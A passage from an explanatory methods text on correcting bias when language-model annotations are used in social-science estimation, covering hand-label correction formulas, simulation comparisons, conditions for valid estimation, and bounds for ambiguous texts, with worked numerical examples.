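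In a comparison between groups, the correction has to cover each group separately. In the opening example, the model's share is too low by 1 point in the Herald and 3 points in the Courier. Adding these back gives 10% for both. If the team pooled the two papers, it would add the average of 2 points to each and get 11% and 9%, and the false difference would survive. Ludwig and colleagues give the general version for a regression in which the label is the outcome:

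Corrected slope = slope using the model's labels − slope from regressing (model label − human label) on the same variable in the sample

In the example, both slopes are 2 points, so the corrected difference is zero. With 5,000 articles and 500 hand labels per newspaper, its margin of error is about 2.0 points, compared with 3.7 for hand labels alone. The gain is large here because this model makes few mistakes. Even so, the study would probably miss a real difference of 1 point between the newspapers.

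The correction formula is different when the label is an explanatory variable. According to Fang and colleagues, the Python package ppi_py corrects only outcomes, while the R package dsl corrects both outcomes and explanatory variables.

### Hand labels alone or a corrected model

Studies disagree about whether the model's labels are worth keeping once a team has hand labels. Ludwig and colleagues tested this in a simulation using congressional bills whose topics trained coders had already labelled. They drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for 250 of them, and repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of topic, variable, model and prompt. Estimates from the model's labels alone were usually biased. Estimates corrected with the human labels were reliably unbiased, their 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, and they were on average more precise than estimates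 from the 250 human labels alone. Using 125 human labels gave similar results.

Baumann and colleagues compared 21 ways of using hand labels. When they simply mixed the human labels in with the model's, 30% to 38% of the hypotheses without a real difference still produced a statistically significant one. One correction method brought this down to the expected 5% with as few as 100 human labels, but it raised the rate of missed differences by up to 60 percentage points compared with simply mixing the labels. Using 1,000 randomly sampled human labels without the model worked best overall, with a risk of a wrong conclusion of about 20%. Picking the model that scored best on the hand labels lowered this risk by only about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

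The two results are less contradictory than they look, because the benefit of the correction depends on how closely the model's labels match the human ones. The topic of a bill is often plain from its description, but Baumann and colleagues included tasks such as judging ideology and factual accuracy, on which the models did much worse. They also counted significant results, and a corrected estimate with an appropriately wide interval will often not be significant when the effect is small. A team can predict whether the correction will help by calculating both margins of error from its own hand labels.

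The real differences that the correction misses shouldn't count heavily against it, because analyses of uncorrected labels find more real differences partly by finding more differences overall, including false ones. Still, a team that can label 1,000 texts by hand and needs only a rough estimate of a category's share may not need the model.

### Conditions for using a model's labels in estimation

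Ludwig and colleagues separate two uses of language models. In a prediction problem, researchers use text to forecast something else, such as whether a share price will rise. In an estimation problem, they measure something in the text and relate it to other variables, as in most of the studies that use annotation. Estimation is valid under these conditions:

1. There is a way of measuring the concept that the researcher would trust if time and money were unlimited, such as careful reading by an expert.
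2. The researcher's choice of texts is unrelated to what the model saw in training. This holds if the study covers a whole collection or a random sample of it.
3. Either the model's labels match the trusted measurement on every text, or the researcher applies that measurement to a random sample and corrects the estimate.

Ludwig and colleagues demand a perfect match because they are asking what would let researchers trust a model in any study without checking. A small average error can't guarantee that, because the few errors may all fall on one party's bills. A single study needs only labels whose errors are unrelated to the variables in its own analysis, but researchers can't know whether the errors meet that condition without some hand labels.

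They also argue that correction makes searching through prompts less risky, because the corrected estimates all measure the same quantity. That is true on average, but the estimates still vary by chance, so a researcher who tries 20 prompts and reports the most striking result will still mislead readers. Choosing the prompt with the smallest estimated bias, as they suggest, also risks underestimating that bias (the winner's curse) unless the correction uses separate hand labels.

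Some researchers have no hand labels and try to model the errors instead, for example by using the labels from one prompt to correct those from another. Ludwig and colleagues reject this because the errors of different prompts and models are correlated, and Gun's finding that different models share errors supports them. They advise collecting a small sample of hand labels. *When Predictions Become Regressors* (2026) argues that this may not be feasible and proposes a split-sample correction that needs no hand labels. Some collections may be impossible to hand-code, for instance if only a few specialists can read them. For most news articles, though, labeling a few hundred takes some days of work, which is a weak reason to rely on assumptions nobody can check.

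### Texts with no single right label

Sometimes the trusted measurement doesn't exist for every text, because careful readers who follow the codebook can defend either answer. Bias correction can't help with these texts, since it needs one correct label for each. Nakamura and colleagues, whose 14 replications suggested that such texts cause much of the disagreement among annotators, propose reporting a range. The researcher marks the ambiguous texts and counts all of them first as no and then as yes:

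Lowest share = clear yes / all texts

Highest share = (clear yes + ambiguous) / all texts

If 140 of 1,000 articles clearly contain a corporate position and 80 are ambiguous, the share of articles containing one is between 14% and 22%. Unlike a margin of error, this range doesn't shrink as the collection grows.

The researchers can't read every article to decide which are ambiguous, so they read a random sample and use disagreement among several models as a rough signal for the rest. They then correct that signal using the same formula as before, with "ambiguous" in place of the label.

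Nakamura and colleagues tried this on the question of which countries present climate change as a security threat in United Nations speeches. The original study argued that the five permanent members of the Security Council gain from this framing, because it moves the issue to a body they control, while small island states may resist it. Nakamura's team wrote a more detailed codebook, reviewed 200 random passages and judged 24 of them ambiguous. One passage calls climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival" but does not suggest that the Security Council should deal with it. Seven open-weight models then labelled all 4,525 passages.

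In a regression, the label given to an ambiguous passage can raise or lower the estimate, depending on who gave the speech. The lower bound gives each ambiguous passage the label that lowers the estimate, and the upper bound uses the label that raises it. The bounds were so wide that different defensible labels could reverse the sign of the estimated effect. The uncorrected regression and design-based supervised learning gave much narrower intervals because both assume that every passage has one correct label.

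An example shows why the bounds get so wide. Suppose 20% of one group's speeches and 10% of another's clearly use the security framing, and another 12% in each group are ambiguous. The difference could be as low as 20 − 22 = −2 percentage points or as high as 32 − 10 = 22. It would be −2 only if none of the ambiguous speeches in the first group used the framing and all of those in the second did, which is very unlikely if the same people code both groups by the same rules. Nakamura and colleagues also advise marking a text as ambiguous whenever another label is defensible, which widens the range further.

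The bounds are therefore more useful as a test of a finding than as an estimate. If a difference keeps its sign in the worst case, its direction doesn't depend on how the borderline texts are labeled. If the sign can change, the finding may still be true, but the researcher should first try to settle the borderline texts with a clearer rule.
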